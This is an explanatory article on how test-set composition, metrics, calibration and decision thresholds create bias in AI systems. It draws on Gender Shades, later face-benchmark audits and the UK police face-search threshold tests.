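# Bias from the evaluation and calibration of AI systems

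## What are evaluation and calibration, and how can they introduce bias?

Evaluation tests how well an AI system does its job. Calibration relates the numbers a system or instrument produces to something known, such as the frequency of an event or the values found in a reference population. Developers, buyers and regulators rely on both when they choose a system and interpret its output. Both can introduce bias, meaning a systematic error or disadvantage that affects one group of people more than others.

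Biased AI often comes from biased training data, as people usually assume. A group can also lose out because the test included few of its members, or because somebody chose the cut-off for a decision with other people in mind. A different test or cut-off can change which system a hospital buys or whom a bank turns down, even if the model and its training data stay the same.

### From data to decision

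*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates the life cycle of a machine learning system with the example of a lender that wants software to help with loan applications. The team first chooses a target population, such as everyone in one state who has applied for a loan. It then collects records of some applicants' income, debts, occupation, and whether they repaid an earlier loan. Repayment is the label, the answer the model should learn to predict. With records on 1,000 people, the team might train the model on 600, compare versions of it on another 100, and keep 300 for the final test. Because those 300 weren't used to train the model or choose between versions, its results on them should indicate how it will do with new applicants.

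The team may also run the model on a benchmark, a shared test set and metric that let outsiders compare systems. Then the lender deploys the model on its use population, the people who actually apply, who may not resemble the original 1,000.

The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, taken here as the estimated probability that the applicant will default. To turn scores into decisions, the lender needs a threshold, the score above which the system flags an application for refusal. Suppose 60 of the 300 people in the test set defaulted and 240 repaid. The base rate, how common the predicted outcome is in a group, is then 20%. Suppose also that a threshold of 0.3 flags 42 of the defaulters and 36 of the people who repaid. The false negative rate is the share of people the system should flag that it misses, here 18 out of 60, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people it should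 not flag that it flags anyway, here 36 out of 240, or 15%.

Now the lender lowers the threshold to 0.2. The system catches 51 of the 60 defaulters, but it also flags 72 people who would have repaid. The false negative rate has halved to 15% and the false positive rate has doubled to 30%, with no change to the model. The lender may like this trade and honest applicants will not. (Which error gets which name depends on what counts as the positive outcome. Suresh and Guttag count approval as the positive, so in their version a deserving applicant who gets a refusal is a false negative.)

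Overall accuracy captures little of this. At the 0.3 threshold, the system is right about 246 of the 300 people, or 82%. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 80% of them but would miss every defaulter.

All these rates also depend on the ground truth, the labels that the test treats as correct. The lender only knows whether the people it lent to repaid, so it has no ground truth for the applicants it refused. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) note in *The Gold in Bias* that the standard metrics rely on labels being objectively true, and that this assumption often fails when the data do not cover the full range of cases the system will handle.

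### Two senses of calibration

Statisticians call a score calibrated when the predicted probability agrees with the observed frequency. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores for heart surgery, explains that if a well-calibrated model predicts a 10% risk of death for a group of patients, about 10% of them die. Calibration is independent of how well a model ranks people. A loan model that predicted double each applicant's true risk would still put the applicants in the right order, but a threshold of 0.3 would turn away people whose real risk is 15%. The same review reports that studies of machine learning in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

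In its older sense, calibration applies to measuring instruments. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines it as a two-step operation that compares an instrument's readings with known values from measurement standards, then uses that comparison to turn a new reading into a result. A laboratory can calibrate a scale this way with certified weights. No such standard defines a healthy blood value, so medicine uses a population instead. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, a 2024 review, describes the usual procedure, in which laboratories measure a defined group of reference individuals and take the middle 95% of their results as the reference interval. By construction, 5% of people without disease fall outside it, half below and half above.

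The interval is an example of a reference norm, the population values used to judge whether an individual's measurement is normal. It can misclassify people who differ from the reference group. For example, if a substance averages 100 in the reference population, with a standard deviation of 10, the normal range runs from about 80 to 120. When healthy members of another group average 95 with the same spread, about 7% of them will fall below the range even with an accurate instrument, compared with 2.5% of the reference population.

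In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe unrepresentative benchmark data as a miscalibration of the instrument used to test AI systems. They argue that benchmarks with such data end up rewarding biased outputs.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework because they found the phrase "data is biased" too blunt to be useful. They sort the ways a system can come to harm people by the stage at which the trouble enters, and allow that the categories overlap:

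- Historical bias arises when the data describe the world accurately and the world itself is the problem, as when a model associates "nurse" with women because the texts it learned from do.
- Representation bias arises when the development sample contains too little of some part of the population, and the model then works badly for those people.
- Measurement bias comes from features or labels that are poor stand-ins for the real quantity, or worse stand-ins for some groups, as arrests are for crime where police patrol some communities more heavily.
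- Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same inputs mean different things.
- Learning bias arises when modelling choices, such as the objective of the training or a drive to make the model compact, widen the gaps in performance.
- Evaluation bias arises when the benchmark data do not represent the use population.
- Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than its intended purpose, for instance when a court uses a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a sentence.

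In this scheme, evaluation bias comes from the data, and a badly chosen metric can make it worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines evaluation bias more widely, as occurring when either the benchmark dataset or the metrics fail to capture the population on which the system will be used. The wider definition seems better, because an average can hide a system's failures on one group even when the test set matches that population exactly.

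Suresh and Guttag also give a formal picture. Write *f* for the trained model, *X* and *Y* for the inputs and labels in the evaluation data, and *k* for the function that computes the metric. The reported result is

*E* = *k*(*f*, *X*, *Y*).

The training data affect this expression only through *f*. Collecting more training data may produce a better model, but it does not change *k*, *X* or *Y*. The remedies for evaluation bias are therefore to compute a different metric or to change the evaluation data.

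More training data can help with other problems. Suresh and Guttag describe a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women, and who fixes it by adding records of women. Her colleague tries the same with a hiring model, without success, because his labels are human ratings that already disadvantage women. Adding training data would not have repaired a test set with hardly any women in it. Such a test would barely show the heart model's failure before the fix, or its improvement afterwards.

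### Two models and one test set

The result of an evaluation depends heavily on who is in the test set. For example, an evaluation might compare two models on a test set in which 95% of the people belong to group A and 5% to group B.

| | Right on A | Right on B | Overall, 95% A and 5% B | Overall, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98% | 70% | 96.6% | 84% |
| Model 2 | 96% | 95% | 95.95% | 95.5% |

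The overall accuracy is a weighted average, which for Model 1 is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70 = 96.6. Anyone choosing by the benchmark will pick Model 1, but Model 2 would score more than eleven points higher on a test with equal numbers from each group. Under the benchmark's weights, one point of accuracy on A counts as much as nineteen points on B, so a developer who wants to rank higher has little reason to improve accuracy on B. In a test of 2,000 people, Model 1 makes 68 errors, and 30 of them affect the 100 members of B.

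Equal numbers from each group are not automatically the right weights either. Model 1 leads by 2 points on A and trails by 25 on B, so the two models tie when B makes up 2/27 of the population, about 7.4%. Above that share, Model 2 makes fewer errors in total. Below it, Model 1 is more accurate overall but still wrong for three in ten members of B. The fault then lies in relying on a single average, not in the test data. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define as assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. They call the idea conceptually simple but warn that design choices affect the conclusions. One difficulty is that a group may be small in the test set. A test set of 300 people with 5% from group B has only 15 people from B, and a single changed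 answer moves their accuracy by almost seven points.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) audited ten widely used benchmarks, most of them for recommendation and for predicting links in networks of facts. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have covered. When a benchmark drops whole test questions, the weighted average above applies directly, so the difference between two models on the full target is the sum of their differences on the kept and excluded parts, each multiplied by that part's share. To test whether omissions matter in practice, Li took a benchmark based on the lexical database WordNet and restored the missing entries as candidate answers. One of 15 pairs of models changed places, but that reversal disappeared under a second metric, and also when Li reweighted the restored entries to resemble the original ones. Omissions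 can therefore reverse a ranking, but a lopsided test set alone is not enough reason to presume that they have.

Shifts in the scores themselves seem more common. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 language models and pruned questions from over-represented topics. Overall accuracy changed significantly on the uneven benchmarks, including the medical test PubMedQA, and stayed fairly steady on the even ones. Both studies deal with topics and database entries rather than groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of people.

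### Hidden failures and wrong decisions

Evaluation and calibration harm people in different ways. Evaluation does so indirectly. A test report that puts Model 1 at 96.6% conceals a failure, and the harm follows when a lender buys the model because of the report. The best-known example comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 audit which found that commercial face analysis software performed poorly on dark-skinned women.

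A threshold or norm directly affects the person being assessed. A healthy patient can be misclassified because their blood value falls below a normal range derived from a different group, and an innocent person can be misclassified because their photograph scores above the cut-off in a police face search. Disclosing the error rate does not prevent these errors. The lender in the example could publish its 30% false positive rate and still flag 72 applicants who would have repaid.

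Maghool and Ceravolo's catalogue of biases distinguishes evaluation bias, which lies in how people define and measure good performance rather than in the model itself, from "thresholding bias", which arises when a cut-off turns a score into a classification. The distinction matters for fixing bias because better reporting reveals a hidden failure but changes no decision until someone moves the threshold or replaces the norm. In practice, evaluation bias often leads to thresholding bias. For example, a team that picks the threshold with the highest accuracy on a test set with 95% from group A will end up with a threshold that suits group A.

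### Where the line with data bias blurs

The lender's 300 test records came from the same 1,000 records as its training data, so whatever kept a group out of the training data also kept it out of the test data. This makes it hard to say whether the problem is representation bias or evaluation bias. In research, training and test data usually share a source. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, reviewed 200 papers from leading language and vision conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Few reported separate results for any subsets of the test data.

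Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give an example relevant to lenders. Small firms that go bankrupt often vanish from the records while those that survive remain, so bankruptcy looks rarer among small firms than it is. A test set split from those records is missing the same firms, so it can favour a model that has learned the understated bankruptcy rate over one that fits the real population. Hosseininasab and Shugan also prove that the observed data alone cannot separate the true risk from the effect of the missing records. More data from the same source therefore cannot solve the problem, and a fair test needs outside information, such as a follow-up of the missing cases.

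In weather forecasting, the choice of test set can reverse the apparent direction of a model's bias. Collections of rain data usually over-represent wet weather, because heavy rain is rare and important. In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) trained one model on rain-rich data and another on an even sample, then tested each on both kinds of data. On the even test set, which matches real operating conditions, the first model forecast light rain 1.54 times as often as it occurred. On the rain-rich test set, the same model's ratio was 0.69, which made it appear to forecast light rain too rarely. The evenly trained model's ratio also fell, from 1.38 to 0.59. A developer who relied on the rain-rich test would have made a model forecast more rain when it already forecast light rain too often.

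In theory, an ideal model would even look perfectly calibrated on a test set selected in the same way as its training set, no matter how miscalibrated it was in use. The real models, however, looked miscalibrated on both tests. Metzl and colleagues could recover the true figure of 1.54 from the rain-rich test set by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. That correction requires a known, nonzero chance of selection for every case, which a lender does not have for the bankrupt firms that never reached its files.

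## How can a test population hide failures for some groups?

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They first checked who was in two existing test sets, IJB-A and Adience. The US standards agency NIST had released IJB-A in 2015, aiming for geographic diversity. Adience, from 2014, was built to test software that guesses gender and age. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled one photo of each person by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the 500 people in IJB-A and 86.2% of the 2,194 people in Adience whose photos were clear enough to label. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A (22 people) and 7.4% of Adience.

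Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and with populations whose skin tones are near either the light or the dark end of the human range. They labelled skin type instead of race because skin can vary widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. A dermatologist assigned the final labels on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which reduced the effect of labels that were off by one type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

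In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the share of each group that each system misclassified.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
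| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A test set with fewer of them would have made all three products look much better. With the same error rate in each group but IJB-A's mix of people, the overall error rate would have been about 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. These estimates ignore the fact that IJB-A's photos are harder. *Gender Shades* shows that a developer who tested on a set like Adience or IJB-A would have had little chance of noticing the problem. It doesn't show that either set misled these companies, because none of them had published results on existing gender benchmarks.

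Differences in photo quality can't explain most of the gap in error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the 437 portraits had the most consistent pose and lighting and the widest spread of skin types. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of them and IBM 33.1%, while no other group had an error rate above 5.7% on any system. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

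### The follow-up audits

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst group shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM still had a gap of 16.7 points, down from 34.4. These improvements did not come with worse results elsewhere, and overall error fell at all three companies.

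Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither misclassified any lighter men. Nobody had run these products on the same portraits in 2017, so we can't tell whether they had improved. In August 2018 their error rates were roughly the same as those of the named companies a year earlier. That fits the idea that publicity pushed the named companies to act, but a commentary in Communications of the ACM notes that it does not prove it. There were only five companies, and they differed in more than whether the first audit had named them.

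Amazon's later results add some support. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. When the systems classified gender, the accuracy gap between the best and worst group was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which the second audit had named. For Clarifai, which no audit had covered, the gap was 19.1 points. These photos differ from the parliamentary portraits, so Amazon's results are not directly comparable with its earlier ones. But Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points when guessing age, even with any guess within eight years counted as correct, and darker-skinned women again had the lowest accuracy. Raji and colleagues suspect that companies fix only the tasks that somebody audits in public.

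A company can also choose how to run the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the benchmark, while the auditors measured 17.0%. IBM counted only the answers its system gave with more than 99% confidence.

### Face benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older test sets, though they now often report results on balanced sets as well. *Gender Shades* criticized Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photos that had long been the standard test for face recognition and that an earlier estimate put at 83.5% White. *SynthFaces* (2026) applied a race classifier to that set and four other standard benchmarks, and found that 62.7% to 88.0% of the photo pairs in each showed White faces. These figures are approximate because the classifier can mislabel faces, but the skew is too large for labelling errors to explain.

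*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas that Sony AI released in November 2025. Everyone pictured consented and was paid. They reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a picture. Images from Africa make up 44.7% of the set. Collecting photos this way is expensive. Sony bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, spent about $450,000 more on checking, legal work and a data platform, and then discarded almost two thirds of the images, mainly over quality, paperwork or suspected fraud.

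Even with that budget, Sony did not get the population it had planned. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that the specification called for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the finished set has too few older people and too few people with lighter skin. Participants had to pass an English test, and residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. Fraud checks made the imbalance worse, because the suspicious images that Xiang and colleagues removed were more likely to show people from the same two underrepresented groups. They speculate that this was partly because vendors paid more for people who were hard to recruit, which gave others a reason to pose as them.

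*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) gets self-reported labels more cheaply by using candidate registrations. Brazilian politicians declare their race or colour when they register as candidates, and the benchmark pairs those declarations with 547,519 frames from public videos of 5,103 politicians. The software has to find each person among 70,861 official portraits. The categories follow the Brazilian census and include *parda*, which 45.3% of Brazilians chose in 2022 and which has no direct equivalent in American or European schemes. A benchmark without *parda* could not report an error rate for the largest group in the country. Self-declaration has its own problems, since quotas and public campaign funding may affect what a candidate declares.

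### How many people does a group need?

Including a group in a test helps only if there are enough of its members to measure anything. Suppose a system fails for a share *p* of a group and the test contains *n* of its members, picked at random. The failure rate in the test will differ from *p* by chance, with a standard error of

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. *Gender Shades* tested about 271 darker women, so IBM's measured error rate of 34.7% has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the true rate plausibly lies between 29% and 40%. With only the 22 darker women in IJB-A, the standard error would have been 10 points and the range 15% to 55%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it requires testing four times as many people.

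Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. If a system fails for 5% of group A and 10% of group B, a test needs about 430 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Even with 10,000 people from A, it would still need about 290 from B. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate these numbers for several fairness metrics and for groups of unequal size, and notes that auditors have had little guidance on this.

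An error rate is often based on fewer people than the size of the test set suggests. If 20% of the 15 people from group B in the lender's test set defaulted, the false negative rate for B is based on only three people, and each missed defaulter adds 33 percentage points. Using several photos of the same person causes a similar problem. *Saving Face* used 20 photos of each celebrity, which gives 400 photos per group but only 20 people. If a system makes an error on one photo of someone, it will probably make errors on other photos of them, so the 400 photos provide much less information than photos of 400 different people would.

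The standard error formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, because it gives a standard error of zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures among 60 people is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. In the South African part of *Gender Shades*, all three systems classified every lighter-skinned woman correctly, but there were only about 27 of them, so a true error rate of around 10% would not be surprising. The comparison with darker-skinned women still holds, because there were about 154 of them and even the lowest of their three error rates, Microsoft's 23.8%, is unlikely to reflect a true rate below 17%.

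### Combinations of race, gender and age

Sample sizes fall quickly when a test population is divided by several characteristics at once. A test of 1,000 people with five racial categories, two genders and four age bands has 40 cells, with an average of 25 people per cell. If one racial group makes up 5% of the sample, its cells average about six people each. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them contain nine images or fewer.

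*Gender Shades* shows that evaluating each characteristic separately can hide high error rates for particular combinations. Face++ misclassified 0.8% of lighter men, 0.7% of darker men and 6.0% of lighter women. If the effects of skin type and gender added up, its error rate for darker women would be 5.9%, but it was 34.5%. The same calculation gives 7.7% for Microsoft and 18.8% for IBM, against measured rates of 20.8% and 34.7%.

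Analysts tend to drop very small groups or lump them together as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The paper instead proposes fitting a regression to the whole test set, so that the estimate for a small group also uses data from people who share some of its characteristics. This can give usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. But a regression with the wrong structure can hide the kind of failure that Face++ had, so the method also needs tests of how well the regression fits.

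Some groups are too small for any statistical test to detect unfair treatment. If a system refuses half of all applicants, the probability that it refuses all four members of some group by luck is 1 in 16, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. Even refusing all four would therefore not count as significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and refusal rates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that above the limit, detection becomes more likely only gradually as groups get larger. The same artificial gap of 0.15 was significant in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120.

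Testing many groups also increases the risk of false alarms, and the usual correction makes small groups even harder to assess. Forty cells allow 780 pairwise comparisons, so a simple correction would require a *p*-value below 0.00007 instead of 0.05. When Xiang and colleagues compared groups in FHIBE, they applied this kind of correction and left out groups with fewer than ten people. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that a group may be missing from the list of disparities only because it was too small.

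*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors call such groups unresolved and report each group's size and the smallest gap the test could have found. That seems right, since readers can easily mistake "no significant difference" for evidence that there is no problem. When auditors can't find more people from a group, the paper suggests other kinds of evidence, such as the features a system uses and how its decision procedure works.

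### Mirroring the population or balancing the groups

A test set can match the use population's mix of groups or include equal numbers from each group. Suppose the test set has 1,000 people, the use population is 95% group A and 5% group B, and the system fails for 5% of A and 10% of B. The table shows the failure rates with their 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| | 950 from A, 50 from B | 500 from each |
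|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in A | 5% ± 1.4 | 5% ± 1.9 |
| Failure rate in B | 10% ± 8.3 | 10% ± 2.6 |
| Failure rate in use | 5.25% ± 1.4 | 5.25% ± 1.8, after reweighting |

The mirrored set gives a slightly better estimate of how many failures will occur in use, but almost no reliable information about B. The balanced set measures B about three times as precisely and A almost as precisely as the mirrored set does. Its raw average of 7.5% doesn't describe any real population, but weighting each group's rate by its share of the use population gives the right figure. The balanced set is the better choice for most evaluations that concern groups.

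Reweighting requires knowing whom the system will be used on, and census data may not show this. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments that found African Americans were more likely than other people to be subject to face recognition searches. A test set that mirrored the general population would give African Americans too little weight.

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) argue in *Representation in AI Evaluations* that test data should aim for neither proportional nor equal numbers from each group. Random samples suit opinion polls, but in an AI evaluation the majority dominates them. The team, mostly from DeepMind, reviewed 32 papers from a leading conference's 2022 track on datasets and benchmarks and found only three that explicitly considered groups when building a dataset. Their main example is a filter for hate speech in Portuguese. A random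 sample of posts would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, and would miss that *bicha*, a slur in Brazil, means a queue in Portugal. Equal numbers from each country would be an improvement, but the developer would still learn little about how people in Mozambique insult each other from a thousand near-identical posts.

Bergman and colleagues propose an alternative, "subject-domain representation", which asks developers to cover the variety of situations that matter within each group. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, the test might need ten times as many Portuguese examples, despite Portugal's much smaller population. They also want the test to represent the people whose data pass through the system, who are often not its users. In a police face search, for example, the user is an officer, but the person at risk is whoever is in the photo. The proposal is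 demanding because someone has to know which variety matters before sampling it. But it identifies a real limit of reweighting, which in effect copies the people already in the sample. Giving 50 people from group B ten times the weight does not add anyone whose face, dialect or circumstances the sample missed.

Reweighting also cannot account for people whom a benchmark's rules exclude, just as it could not recover the bankrupt firms missing from a lender's files. Li offers a way to judge how much such an exclusion could matter. Suppose a benchmark leaves out a share *W* of the test questions or people in its target population, and one model leads another by Δ on the rest. The order reverses on the full population only if that lead is worse by more than Δ/*W* on the excluded part. For example, if a model leads by 2 points on a benchmark that leaves out 20% of the target population, its lead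 would have to be more than 10 points worse on the excluded people, putting it more than 8 points behind its rival there, for the ranking to reverse. Differences of that size between groups are unusual in many fields, though *Gender Shades* found larger ones. Finding out whether the ranking does reverse requires data on the excluded people. Li therefore recommends that anyone who publishes a ranking name the population and the metric it applies to.

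### Is a balanced test set enough?

A test population can have equal numbers in each category and still hide failures, because somebody has to choose the categories. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, used in *Gender Shades*, was close to balanced on skin type and gender, but it included no Asian or Latin American parliament, so it could not test whether Face++, a Chinese product, did better on Asian faces. Its skin-type scale is also lopsided, since three of its six types cover people whom others would see as White. Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities when they divided people by both skin tone and ancestry than by either alone, which suggests that one is a poor substitute for the other. Some of that increase is expected, because results for smaller groups vary more by chance.

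Image conditions matter at least as much. When Xiang and colleagues tested software that detects people in photos, it did better on darker skin in FHIBE and better on lighter skin in FACET, an earlier benchmark. FHIBE's detailed labels helped explain the conflict. Performance depended on pose, on whether people were hugging and on how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant in images showing most of the body. Anyone using only one of the benchmarks would have confidently concluded that the software worked better on one skin tone, but which one would have depended on the benchmark.

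Diano and colleagues found something similar in the Brazilian videos. They sorted the frames by difficulty, and the system they tested put the right politician first in 99.97% of easy frames, 98.97% of medium frames and 19.10% of hard frames. It was nearly perfect for every racial group on easy and medium frames, but on hard frames it did best on white politicians and worst on those who had declared themselves yellow (the census term for people of East Asian descent) or indigenous. Only 5% of frames were hard, so the overall accuracy of 95.4% mostly reflects conditions in which the groups barely differ. The order of the groups also depended on the task, with the indigenous group having the highest accuracy when the system also had to decide whether a person was among the portraits at all.

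These results come from a single model. A frame counted as hard if a face recognition model gave it a low similarity to the politician's portrait, so low accuracy on hard frames partly follows from that definition. Sorting frames this way could also hide a disparity between groups. If the model represents one group's faces poorly, more of that group's frames will count as hard, and comparing groups within each category will miss part of the gap.

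Tests of face verification, where software decides whether two photos show the same person, also depend on how the tester pairs photos of different people to measure false matches. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses two test sets. RFW takes the most difficult pairs within each ethnic group, and BFW pairs people at random. Two people picked at random usually look nothing alike, so a system can have a low false match rate on BFW and a much higher one on RFW, even though both sets have equal numbers from every group.

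## How does the choice of threshold change who bears the errors?

Face-comparison software needs a threshold, and moving it changes both how many errors occur and which groups bear them. The UK Police National Database (PND), which pools records from police forces across the country, is an unusually well-documented example. Its face search covers about 19 million custody photos, which officers take of people they detain. Police run about 25,000 of these searches each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the current software.

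### How a face search works

Investigators start with a probe image, a picture of someone they want to identify, such as a still from a shop's CCTV. The software turns the face into a set of numerical features and compares them with those of every photo in the gallery, the collection it searches. It gives each photo a similarity score, discards those that score below the threshold, and returns the highest-scoring of the rest as a ranked candidate list. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

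A score of 0.8 is not an 80% probability that two photos show the same person, and it may mean something quite different in another company's software. Testing a threshold is the only way to learn what error rates it produces.

Face search software can fail to return the gallery photo of the person in the probe image. It can also return candidates when that person has no photo in the gallery, in which case every candidate is the wrong person. The false positive rate of a face search is the share of searches for people with no gallery photo that return at least one candidate.

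A wrong candidate is someone in the gallery who may become a suspect, so the error harms them and does little direct harm to the person in the probe image. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so when searches for Black women have a high false positive rate, the harm falls mostly on Black women with custody photos. Some people in the gallery should not be there. Computer Weekly reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner said the PND held "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully kept custody images, while a former commissioner for England and Wales thought in 2023 that there were probably several million.

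A single threshold gives groups different error rates when their scores have different distributions. Suppose that, in searches with no true match, the highest-scoring wrong photo averages 0.62 for group A and 0.70 for group B, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.065. A threshold of 0.75 is two standard deviations above A's average, so 2.3% of A's searches produce a false positive. It is only 0.77 standard deviations above B's average, so 22% of B's searches do. A likely reason for such a shift is that the software was trained on too few faces like those in B and is worse at telling them apart.

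### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the PND's software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, for the Home Office. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Their photos included custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and selfies. NPL placed one portrait of each volunteer in a gallery with about 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photos split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It then ran 3,513 searches with a true match in the gallery and 3,914 without one.

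With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even when the person being searched for isn't in the gallery. The table shows the results at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women | True matches found, White | True matches found, Asian | True matches found, Black |
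|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black subjects was about 140 times the rate for White subjects. Black women accounted for nearly all of the false positives among Black subjects, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for the oldest group, who were in their forties or older.

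At a threshold of 0.9, the false positives disappeared and the remaining errors were missed matches. The software missed 13% of true matches for Black subjects and 2% for Asian subjects. Black men, who had few false positives at 0.8, had the highest miss rate, at 17%. Missed matches also harm different people than false positives do. A miss may help a suspect, but the victim of the crime loses a lead, and so does a family waiting for the police to identify a body.

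The table also suggests that the groups' scores differ in more than one way. Asian subjects had many false positives at low thresholds and few misses at high ones, as would happen if all their scores were somewhat higher. A higher threshold for Asian subjects alone would bring their error rates closer to everyone else's. For Black women, though, a separate threshold would not be enough. At 0.9 the software found 90.1% of their true matches, close to the 92.1% for White women, but wrong photos scored much higher for Black women. Their scores for correct and incorrect matches overlap more, so no threshold could give them both of the error rates that White women had at 0.8.

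### How solid are the numbers?

The finding that Black and Asian subjects had more false positives than White subjects at a threshold of 0.8 is secure, but the ratio of 140 is very uncertain. NPL gives the White rate as 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%. When a rate is an average over people, the standard error equals the rate if exactly one person accounts for all the errors, so it looks as though one of the 168 White volunteers produced every White false positive. A second such person would have doubled the White rate and cut the ratio to about 70, while the ratio would have been infinite if there had been no such person.

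The rates also apply only to a gallery of about 180,000 images. If each comparison with a wrong photo has a small chance *f* of scoring above the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* photos has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The PND's gallery is about 100 times larger than the test gallery. A threshold that gives one false positive in 10,000 searches of the test gallery would give about one in 100 searches of the PND. So a false positive rate of 0.0% at a threshold of 0.9 in the test doesn't guarantee a rate near zero in use.

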